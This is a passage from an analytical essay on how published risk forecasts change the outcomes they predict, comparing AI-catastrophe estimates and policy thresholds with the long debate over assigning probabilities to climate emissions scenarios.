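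A stable prediction can have a larger error than an unstable one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the prediction. Suppose the chance of heads is 70 per cent plus a fifth of the amount by which the predicted chance exceeds 50 per cent. Predicting 75 per cent is stable, because the actual chance is then also 75 per cent. Predicting 83.3 per cent raises the actual chance only to 76.7 per cent, so the prediction is wrong, but its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable prediction. The error is smaller because the higher prediction makes heads more likely, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

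Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this "steering", as opposed to "learning" about the world as it is. They also compare stable predictions to echo chambers, because the evidence a stable prediction produces never contradicts it. Stability doesn't make an outcome desirable. In the gradual case, publishing the correct 10.5 per cent leaves a 10.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, while publishing an exaggerated 20 per cent reduces the chance to 2 per cent.

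Retraining also requires outcomes that recur. An analyst can use it to revise an estimate of annual damage from cyberattacks, but not an estimate of the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to make the revision.

### Thresholds that trigger action

The clearest evidence that AI risk estimates affect behaviour comes from rules that specify what must happen when a result reaches a certain level. According to Jackson and colleagues, 16 AI developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, and companies have since published frameworks in which dangerous capabilities trigger stronger security or a pause. California's transparency law requires developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risk and say how they will reduce it. The law defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

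Most of these thresholds concern what an AI can do, such as give "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. A test result can therefore already trigger a rule that changes a company's conduct, but a probability of catastrophe usually can't. Jackson and colleagues describe a threshold network that would change this, because its designers want a calculated probability to trigger pauses or audits.

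Several proposals from 2026 would give such judgements more force:

- OpenAI's leaders want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond "successive capability thresholds", as Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, reports.
- Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest thresholds for when AI that automates AI research would probably pose severe risks. Beyond them, the government would give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research.
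- A draft bill in the US House of Representatives would make developers hire outside auditors to judge whether they are dealing adequately with catastrophic risk. A congressional aide said that the final version would force companies to do what the auditors consider necessary, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

In CENTRY, Banerjee and Raju give each part of an AI system a "risk budget", a limit on how much risk it may contribute. The software automatically adjusts the system as its risk estimates change, so the estimates are meant to affect the risk they measure. Banerjee and Raju prove that the risk stays within budget under certain assumptions.

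A threshold rule can make any published risk estimate wrong by triggering a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose a regulator pauses any release with at least a 10 per cent risk, and a new system would carry a 20 per cent risk if released and 2 per cent if paused. If an analyst allows for the pause and reports 2 per cent, the regulator doesn't pause the release, and the risk is 20 per cent. The rule works only if the analyst reports the risk without a pause. That figure is wrong as a forecast, because the regulator will pause the release, but it is the right figure for deciding whether to pause.

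The rule also makes high estimates hard to check. If the regulator pauses every system that scores above 10 per cent, nobody sees what those systems would have done. Years without a catastrophe would then be consistent with both accurate and greatly exaggerated estimates.

Developers can react to the threshold as well as to the pause. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, includes cases where someone changes an input as little as possible to get a different result from a model. A developer whose system scores 10.2 per cent has a reason to look for a change that lowers the score to 9.9, even if the change doesn't make the system safer.

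### Forecasts that officials have read

Outside such rules, most of the evidence shows that officials have read a forecast or cited a warning. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027* and that it worried him, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*. His statement is good evidence that he read the scenario, but not that it changed any decision.

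Readers may also have misunderstood the published estimates. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) said in *AI 2027* that they were aiming for accuracy and not making a recommendation. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median dates were somewhat later. A reader who took 2027 as their median would have overestimated the urgency.

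In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65 per cent of the pace AI 2027 had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. Ordinary forecasting error is a better explanation for this shortfall than a self-defeating forecast that frightened developers into slowing down, because the well-known pauses came in the second half of 2026, after the period that the original comparison covers.

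Kokotajlo (2026) has since told a Senate subcommittee, in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, that he put the chance of companies automating all AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50 per cent. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, had opened an investigation earlier that month into OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, so the estimate can't have prompted that investigation.

In November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, cited a judgement by the government's AI Security Institute when he called for international controls on AI. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the institute believes, without being certain, that AI could outpace people's ability to control it "on the current course". Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign an agreement on AI in November 2027. He gave the judgement as a reason for acting, so this is stronger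 evidence than Vance's remark, although the judgement was a warning and did not include a probability.

Two days later, Senator Bernie Sanders relied on experts' warnings when he demanded a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. According to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*, he told the Senate that he was not an expert but listened to experts, and he quoted three AI researchers. He also mentioned job losses, cyberattacks and polls in which most Americans wanted more regulation, so he might well have made the same demand without the researchers' warnings.

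Measured trends also appear in policy arguments. Fist and colleagues argue that the government should see more of what companies are doing, citing AI capabilities that double every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. They are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm, so the trends more directly support their case for preparing than any case for a pause.

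The quickest reaction on record followed a personal warning. In September 2026 a researcher leaving Anthropic, Jacob Coxon, accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Within days, members of Congress proposed a new agency, a special session and talks with China. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* quotes a policy adviser as saying that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. The Hugging Face break-in, also in the news at the time, may have made the warning easier to believe. A better test than any of these episodes would be to give randomly chosen officials different risk figures and compare the policies they then favour.

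### Forecasts of a race

Forecasts could also make AI more dangerous by persuading states to hurry, though this is largely conjecture. In RAND's game with a cost of 3, slightly more than 20 per cent doubt about the rival is enough to start a race, so an analyst who put that doubt at 25 per cent could cause one.

*se gyges response to ai 2027*, a LessWrong post, argues that something similar has happened to *AI 2027*. It says people have widely taken the scenario as a cautionary tale about competition with China instead of a warning about unsafe AI, and it cites Vance's interview as an example. If so, the scenario may have strengthened the case for racing, even though it depicts racing as leading to disaster.

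The American government wants to beat China in AI, which the Associated Press describes as one of President Trump's main economic and security priorities. But American officials were treating new technologies as a contest with China long before 2025, so Vance may have read the scenario in light of a view he already held.

Forecasts that AGI is dangerous and forecasts that it is close can also have opposite effects. In RAND's game, convincing countries that acceleration will reduce their payoff by 3 instead of 2 makes mutual restraint possible, but in the repeated version restraint becomes harder if they believe AGI is close. *AI 2027* contains both messages, so an analyst who doesn't know how much weight readers give to each can't tell whether the scenario raises or lowers the risk.

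The best historical parallel is the American overestimate of Soviet missile numbers in the late 1950s, which contributed to a rush to build more American missiles. That estimate concerned weapons thought to exist already, so it is only indirect evidence of how forecasts affect behaviour.

### Estimates that people ignore or dispute

Most published estimates of AI risk may have too little influence to change what developers and governments do. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, dismisses figures such as a 10 per cent chance of extinction as a "gut vibe check" in Narcity's *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*. Trump has rejected guardrails despite the warnings. Even a convinced Congress would struggle to act, because, as Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate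 and 290 in the House. The Democrats will have 56 and at least 250 when the new Congress meets, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

The arithmetic supports this reply when the reaction to a published estimate is weak. If each published percentage point lowered the risk by only 0.02 points, an analyst who ignored this effect would publish 20 per cent when the actual risk was 19.6 per cent. Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe precisely enough for that error to matter.

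The reply is much less convincing when an estimate triggers a rule. An auditor's judgement would bind a company under the proposed American bill even if its chief executive thought it was mere intuition. Public attention can also change faster than analysts revise their models, as it did in September 2026. People who dispute a figure may still act on it. For example, a minister who thinks a 10 per cent estimate is probably exaggerated could reasonably prepare for a 2 per cent risk.

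### What an analyst should publish

An analyst whose estimates influence behaviour may be tempted to choose them for their effect. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes the need for accuracy from the desire to influence the outcome. Doctors, for example, predict an illness partly to prevent it. In the gradual case, an analyst who wants the lowest risk should publish 20 per cent or more, not the correct 10.5 per cent. A company that wants to avoid a pause has the opposite incentive.

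Exaggeration stops working once readers expect it. If they halve every figure they see, publishing 20 per cent leaves a risk of 11 per cent instead of 2, and the analyst would have to publish 40 per cent to get the original effect. Readers would also halve an honest estimate of 10.5 per cent to about 5, and the risk would rise to 15.3 per cent.

One precaution is to keep forecasts apart from recommendations. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes its scenario as a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was meant as a prediction. According to tportal, Kokotajlo hopes that a future president who panics about AI will already know of the *AI 2040* plan. This separation makes the purpose of each scenario clear, but readers can still treat a forecast as advice.

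Analysts can also say whether an estimate allows for the reaction to its own publication. In the gradual case, they could report a risk of 20 per cent without a reaction and 10.5 per cent with one. They would still have to know which figure readers would respond to, because if laboratories responded to the 20 per cent figure, the risk would fall to 2 per cent and both figures would be wrong.

A range can remain true after publication if it is wide enough to include the risk whether or not the laboratories take care. When they take care only at 10 per cent, "between 2 and 20 per cent" is true whatever they do, while "between 8 and 12 per cent" is false in both cases. However, a regulator can't tell from the wide range which choice leads to which risk.

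A risk estimate that is conditional on policy remains true however readers react to it. An estimate of 20 per cent if laboratories don't take care and 2 per cent if they do also gives readers a reason to take care. *AI 2040* has this form, with superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments do nothing and in 2040 if the United States and China act decisively. The AI Security Institute's phrase "on the current course" is a vaguer condition, and climate researchers use emissions scenarios in a similar way.

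A conditional estimate can still be wrong about how rivals will respond to a policy. It also does not give an insurer the overall probability it needs to set a premium. To provide that, the analyst has to estimate how likely the laboratories are to take care, taking into account how they will react to the published estimate.

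## The debate over probabilities for climate emissions scenarios

For decades, climate researchers have published estimates that depend on people's choices, and since 2001 they have argued about whether to say how likely those choices are. Future warming depends partly on physics, such as climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. It also depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit, and therefore on how many children they have, which power stations companies build and what governments tax.

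### Forty scenarios and no probabilities

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, which set out possible emissions paths for the 21st century. The report recommends using scenarios for systems that are "inherently unpredictable" or whose science is very uncertain. According to Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, the report's team used six computer models to produce 40 scenarios and argued that nobody could say how likely any one was.

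The scenarios follow four storylines, which are short accounts of how the world might develop. Van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*, describe them like this:

| Storyline | Direction of the world | Consequences for energy |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Globalised, focused on markets | Fast growth and innovation, energy-hungry lifestyles |
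| A2 | Divided into regions, focused on security and cultural identity | Slow innovation, growing population, more coal |
| B1 | Globalised, focused on the environment and equality | Clean fuels, fewer materials |
| B2 | Divided into regions, focused on sustainability | Medium assumptions for most trends |

A1 has three variants: fossil-intensive (A1FI), renewable (A1T) and balanced (A1B). None of the storylines includes climate policy, so they describe what might happen if governments never set out to limit warming.

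### Users who supply their own odds

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected within a year. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), he argued that governments can't respond sensibly to a danger without knowing how likely it is, and that if experts wouldn't give probabilities, people who knew less would make them up. He later compared leaving out probabilities to telling a policymaker that a meteorite could destroy the Earth without saying how likely that is, which would be useless (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019, *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*).

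Stephen Schneider showed how arbitrary the made-up probabilities could be by counting how many combinations of emissions scenario and climate model passed a temperature threshold. The share depended on which scenarios and models he included. A later figure on his website illustrates this with six cases, which combine the A1FI and A1T scenarios with a low, a middle and a high climate sensitivity (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of one published estimate). A1FI passes the figure's 3.5°C threshold before 2100 at the middle and high sensitivities, and A1T passes it only at the high one.

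| Cases included | Cases above 3.5°C |
|---|---|
| A1T, all three sensitivities | 1 of 3 |
| Both scenarios, all three sensitivities | 3 of 6 |
| A1FI, all three sensitivities | 2 of 3 |
| Both scenarios, without the low sensitivity | 3 of 4 |
| A1FI, without the low sensitivity | 2 of 2 |

Readers who treated these shares as probabilities could put the chance of passing the threshold anywhere from 33 to 100 per cent, even if they agreed about the physics and economics.

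Schneider's prediction about users came true in less than three months. In July 2001, a prominent projection of global warming treated all its emissions scenarios as equally likely, because the IPCC had given no reason to prefer any of them. Ho and colleagues trace this reasoning to the "principle of insufficient reason" of Bernoulli and Laplace. The probabilities it gives depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. For example, A1FI has a probability of 1/12 if the four storylines are equally likely and A1's three variants split its quarter equally, but 1/6 if those variants count as separate scenarios alongside A2, B1 and B2.

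### Choices and repeated events

Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied for the team that had written the scenarios. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements, whereas future emissions will happen only once and depend on the choices of people who influence one another. They concluded that researchers should study all the possible outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely.

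Van Vuuren and colleagues report two further criticisms from the same side. The first is that an expert who assigns a probability without knowing enough to justify it hides that ignorance. The second is that drawing each input separately from its own range can produce combinations that make no sense. In the A1 storyline, for example, fast economic growth lowers birth rates, but independent draws will often combine fast growth with a population boom.

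Schneider answered in 2002 that natural scientists also have to estimate probabilities for things they can't measure. Nobody can double the carbon dioxide on 1,000 Earths and count how many get dangerously hot, yet Grubler and Nakicenovic didn't object to probabilities for climate sensitivity. This is a good answer to the argument about repetition if, as Kadane and Larkey held, a probability is a degree of belief.

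It doesn't answer the argument about choice, because a forecast may lead people to emit less but can't change the climate's sensitivity. But the scenarios leave out climate policy, and a climate negotiator doesn't decide most of what remains, such as how many children people have or how fast the economy grows. Under Barrett and Baum's rule, these can be chance nodes in a model for the negotiator, even though somebody chooses them. B1 is harder to classify because its storyline assumes that people deliberately prefer clean fuels. A government could bring that about, so it shouldn't treat B1 merely as a chance event.

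### Which probabilities would change the decision

Nakicenovic returned to the argument in 2004 with Lempert and two others. They wrote that climate policy involves "deep uncertainty", in which decision-makers don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how likely different inputs are or how to value the outcomes. The usual method, which they call "predict-then-act", requires people to agree on a probability for every important uncertainty before they can compare policies. They recommend starting with the policies and asking what would make each one fail.

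Suppose a coastal city can raise its sea wall by an extra metre for $2 billion, which would prevent $10 billion of damage if global emissions turn out to be high but none otherwise. The extra metre is worth building if the chance of high emissions is above 20 per cent. If one adviser put that chance at 30 per cent and another at 70, the city could add the metre without settling their disagreement. It would need to examine the probability more closely only if a third adviser said 10 per cent.

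Lempert and colleagues illustrate this approach with a real comparison of strategies for cutting emissions. The best strategy depended on two uncertainties, the chance of drastic climate damage and the chance of a highly variable climate. The other uncertainties they considered made little difference. They could show how large these two chances would have to be before a government should abandon the proposed strategy.

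Lempert and colleagues say that the approach is in many respects more subjective than predict-then-act. Analysts choose which models to run, how far to vary the inputs and which policies are politically possible, so a strategy may look safe only because nobody tested the future in which it fails. Lempert and colleagues also concede that predict-then-act works better for well-understood problems, or when there are few ways to hedge. In the sea wall example, someone must still judge whether the chance is above or below 20 per cent, although this is easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

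The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) reported both positions and didn't choose between them.

### Reflexive human uncertainty

*Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?* (Dessai and Hulme, 2004) treats human choice as a separate source of uncertainty. Climate researchers already distinguished uncertainty caused by incomplete knowledge, such as not knowing the climate's sensitivity, from uncertainty caused by natural randomness, such as which years will be stormy. More research can reduce the first kind, and repeated runs of a climate model can show the extent of the second. Dessai and Hulme added a third, reflexive human behaviour, which they define as "actions explicitly influenced by information". People cause climate change, read forecasts of it and can then cut their emissions or prepare for the damage.

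Past behaviour is a poor guide to how people will respond to climate forecasts. An analyst can measure how much less petrol people bought when it became more expensive, but that doesn't establish what they will do after a new warning about the climate. Dessai and Hulme consider such reflexive behaviour largely unpredictable. That may be too pessimistic, since a forecast can in principle allow for its own effects, but a climate forecaster would need to know how several billion people and their governments respond to forecasts.

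Dessai and Hulme, writing about adaptation to a changed climate, think the value of probabilities depends on who is deciding, about what and over how long a period. A port authority planning for the next 20 years has little influence on global emissions, so it can treat them as a background condition. A large government planning for the next 80 years has more influence and therefore more reason to exclude its own choices from the probabilities. Dessai and Hulme suggest combining scenarios with conditional probabilities rather than abandoning probabilities.

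### Probabilities within a storyline

Brian O'Neill developed this combination for population forecasts in *Conditional Probabilistic Population Projections* (2004). He thought experts could say more about the likely course of a trend within a given development path than about how likely the path itself was. For example, it is hard to give a probability distribution for economic growth over a century, because growth depends on whether globalisation continues. The plausible range is narrower if an expert can assume that it does.

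Van Vuuren and colleagues applied the idea to the world's energy system. They used TIMER, a model that simulates yearly investment in energy in 17 regions, and varied 26 inputs, including population, income, oil reserves and the cost of new technology. Where they had only a general range for an input, they gave each storyline half of it, so a storyline with "high" growth got the upper half. They ran the model 750 times for each storyline, drawing a new set of inputs each time, but did not assign probabilities to the storylines themselves.

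Annual emissions in 2100 ranged from 4 to 40 billion tonnes of carbon. For the whole century, the totals were:

| Storyline | Emissions from 2000 to 2100, billion tonnes of carbon |
|---|---|
| B1 | 800 to 1,200 |
| A1, A2 and B2 | 1,200 to 2,500 |

The inputs that mattered also differed between storylines. Population was relatively important in A2, while the speed at which people learned to use energy efficiently mattered more in A1. A single distribution for all possible worlds would have hidden this difference.

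The method doesn't assign probabilities to the storylines, which most experts would find very hard to do, but for some questions those probabilities matter most. Emissions stay below 1,200 billion tonnes in B1 and exceed that level in the other three storylines, so the chance of exceeding it is almost exactly the chance that the world doesn't follow B1. A reader who gives B1 a 10 per cent chance would put the chance of exceeding 1,200 billion tonnes at about 90 per cent, while a reader who gives B1 a 50 per cent chance would put it at about 50 per cent. Van Vuuren and colleagues leave readers to judge how likely B1 is, which is the practice Schneider originally objected to.

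They also had to guess how wide each input's range should be within a storyline. The rule of taking half the general range is simple and easy to check, but a storyline about fast globalisation might reduce the uncertainty about growth by much more than half and leave the uncertainty about oil reserves unchanged.

### Asking the experts anyway

Ho and colleagues, who included van Vuuren, later asked climate experts for the probabilities that the scenarios lacked. When asked directly how likely each of several outcomes is, people often give probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent, because they concentrate on reasons why the outcome in question might happen. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which delegates at the 2015 Paris climate summit made this mistake to an extreme degree.

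The researchers therefore asked for comparisons instead. In their first study, they recruited 44 participants at a 2016 workshop in Venice and divided the possible emissions in 2100 into six ranges. For each of the 15 pairs of ranges, the participants moved a slider to show how much more likely one range was than the other. The researchers then worked out the probabilities that best fitted all 15 answers and let the participants revise the result.

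Asking about every pair also reveals inconsistent answers. Someone who thinks range A is twice as likely as B, and B three times as likely as C, should say that A is six times as likely as C. Ho and colleagues excluded six people whose answers were unusually inconsistent, which left 38.

The median of the 38 experts' medians was about 54 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2100. This is about 15 billion tonnes of carbon, the unit van Vuuren and colleagues used, and is well within their range of 4 to 40. The experts disagreed widely with one another, but they clearly didn't consider all levels of emissions equally likely, which is the usual assumption when scenarios have no probabilities.

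The survey is better evidence of what experts believe than of what will happen. Two-thirds of the respondents who gave their background had worked on the current set of scenarios, and every page of the questionnaire showed the emissions in those scenarios. Their answers could therefore reflect the scenarios' range more than independent knowledge. Ho and colleagues also mention groupthink and the difficulty of imagining very slow changes.

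The experts were also told to assume that climate policy would be "mild, at best" rather than predict it, so the 54 billion tonnes is conditional on governments continuing to do little. The study shows that experts can give probabilities once someone else has specified the most important political choice.

### Putting a price on a tonne

Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, didn't hold that choice fixed. It needed emissions projections to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The US government has used this figure to decide whether regulations are worth their cost. The projections had to run to 2300 because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time.

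The institute asked 10 experts for ranges of future emissions that reflected the policies they expected governments to adopt, and asked how emissions would change if the economy grew faster or slower. The researchers combined the answers with probabilistic projections of population and economic growth, then ran thousands of possible futures through a model of the climate and the damage from climate change. In *Comprehensive Evidence Implies a Higher Social Cost of CO₂*, Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022) estimated an average social cost of $185 a tonne, with a 90 per cent range of $44 to $413. Much of this range comes from uncertainty about the climate and its effects, not about emissions. In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency used the same emissions projections for its own central estimate of $190.

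A government that uses this price is reading a forecast that already includes its own future policies. That could be a serious flaw, like a regulator adopting somebody's 40 per cent chance that it will pass a rule. But the price is for one extra tonne, so it depends only on roughly how much everyone else emits. Suppose one more tonne does $150 of damage in a world with low emissions and $220 in a world with high emissions, and that the two are equally likely. The average is $185. If a strict American policy raised the chance of the low-emissions world from 50 to 60 per cent, the price would fall only to

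0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 220 = $178

The error is small enough to ignore when setting a refrigerator standard. It would matter much more for a global treaty, which might determine which of the two worlds comes about. Governments negotiating that treaty should compare the total damage in each world.

### A model in which policy responds

In *Determinants of Emissions Pathways in the Coupled Climate–Social System*, Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022) tried to calculate climate policy instead of asking experts to predict it. The National Research Council had similarly asked for terrorists' choices to be an output of the analysis.

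The model is a set of feedback loops. Public support for climate policy makes governments more likely to adopt it. The policy leads people to use more clean technology, which becomes cheaper as its makers gain experience, and cheaper technology makes further emissions cuts easier. A new law can also change what people consider normal. Emissions warm the planet, and unusual weather may persuade people that climate change is real, although they also get used to such weather and tend to discount evidence that conflicts with their views.

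Moore and colleagues used past data to rule out some values for the strength of these effects, then simulated 100,000 possible futures. They sorted the results into five clusters, in which warming by 2100 ranged from 1.8 to 3.6°C above the average for 1880–1910. Differences in public perception, the cost of clean technology and the responsiveness of political institutions explained much of the variation.

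An analyst can use this model to study reactions that no fixed scenario contains. For instance, cheaper clean technology affects emissions directly, but can also make a later law easier to pass. However, the share of simulations in a cluster is a probability only if the input ranges are right, and past data only partly constrain those ranges. The people in the model also respond to neighbours, laws and weather by fixed rules, so the Lucas critique still applies. Fixed rules are less of a problem for modelling the general public than they would be for modelling two governments bargaining over a treaty.

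### How a worst case became "business as usual"

By the time Ho and colleagues ran their study, climate researchers were using newer scenarios. One set, the Representative Concentration Pathways, dates from around 2010 and also had no probabilities. Each pathway is named for the extra energy that the atmosphere traps in 2100, which is 8.5 watts per square metre in the highest, RCP8.5.

Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'Business as Usual' Story Is Misleading*, argued that many scientists, journalists and officials had presented RCP8.5 as what would happen if the world carried on as before, when it was meant to explore an unlikely future with very high risk. Reaching RCP8.5 would generally require a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, which is more coal than could be mined, by some estimates.

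Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended the scenario in *RCP8.5 Tracks Cumulative CO₂ Emissions*, finding that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 per cent of those in RCP8.5. This match makes RCP8.5 a reasonable description of the recent past, but it is much weaker evidence about 2100, because most of the scenario's extra coal use comes later in the century and the different scenarios hadn't had long to diverge by 2020.

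The misreading supports Schneider's argument, since readers gave the scenario a high probability that its designers never gave it. But anyone publishing probabilities would have had to keep updating them, and readers might have gone on quoting the old ones. A probability from 2010 would have needed revising because, over the following decade, solar power became far cheaper and governments adopted more climate policies, both of which made heavy coal use less likely.

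The misreading became a political argument in May 2025, when President Trump's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* criticised federal agencies for relying on RCP8.5, which it described as a worst case based on highly unlikely assumptions about coal. Hausfather and Peters also consider those assumptions unlikely, but they wanted researchers to use more plausible scenarios as well, several of which still involve dangerous warming. Rejecting every study that used RCP8.5 would discard valid warnings as well as exaggerated ones.

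Van Vuuren leads the design of the newest set of scenarios, which he and his colleagues describe in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*. They judge that emissions as high as those in the successor to RCP8.5 have become implausible, given the falling cost of renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and recent trends, so the new highest scenario has lower emissions. They still don't give each scenario a probability, but by calling emissions that high implausible, they in effect assign them a probability close to zero and leave users to judge the likelihood of everything lower.

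### Many emitters, few developers

Climate analysts have several advantages over people modelling an AI race, including more data. Van Vuuren and colleagues could check TIMER against three decades of energy use, and countries have kept emissions statistics through recessions, wars and changes of government. Leading AI laboratories have been competing for only a few years, and no government has yet imposed the kind of rule whose effects an analyst would most like to know.

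Emissions also change slowly. A coal-fired power station can run for 40 years, so existing equipment determines much of the next decade's emissions, whatever anyone decides this year. But an AI developer can pause its training within days, as OpenAI did in September 2026, and its rivals can respond before an analyst has updated the risk model.

The number of actors also affects how predictable their combined behaviour is. If 100 emitters of equal size each have an independent 50 per cent chance of cutting emissions, the share that do so will be between 40 and 60 per cent about 95 times in 100. A forecaster can therefore predict the total well without being able to predict what any one emitter will do. If two laboratories each have an independent 50 per cent chance of racing, there is a one in four chance that both race and the same chance that neither does. In the earlier example, the risk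 of catastrophe ranges from 2 to 20 per cent across these outcomes, which the average does not show.

Real emitters aren't independent. Cheap solar panels affect all of them at once, a few countries produce a large share of total emissions, and governments watch one another in climate negotiations. But a power company in Poland rarely decides what to build by guessing what a particular power company in Vietnam will do next month, whereas an AI developer a few months ahead of its only close rival may well base its decisions on what it expects that rival to do.

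An AI analyst could still use the method of van Vuuren and colleagues by writing one storyline in which developers race and another in which a treaty restrains them, then estimating the technical risks within each. As with B1, the result might depend mostly on which storyline comes true. But a climate storyline describes billions of decisions over a century, whereas a single company could quickly break an AI treaty, and the analyst would need to work out whether others would then break it too.
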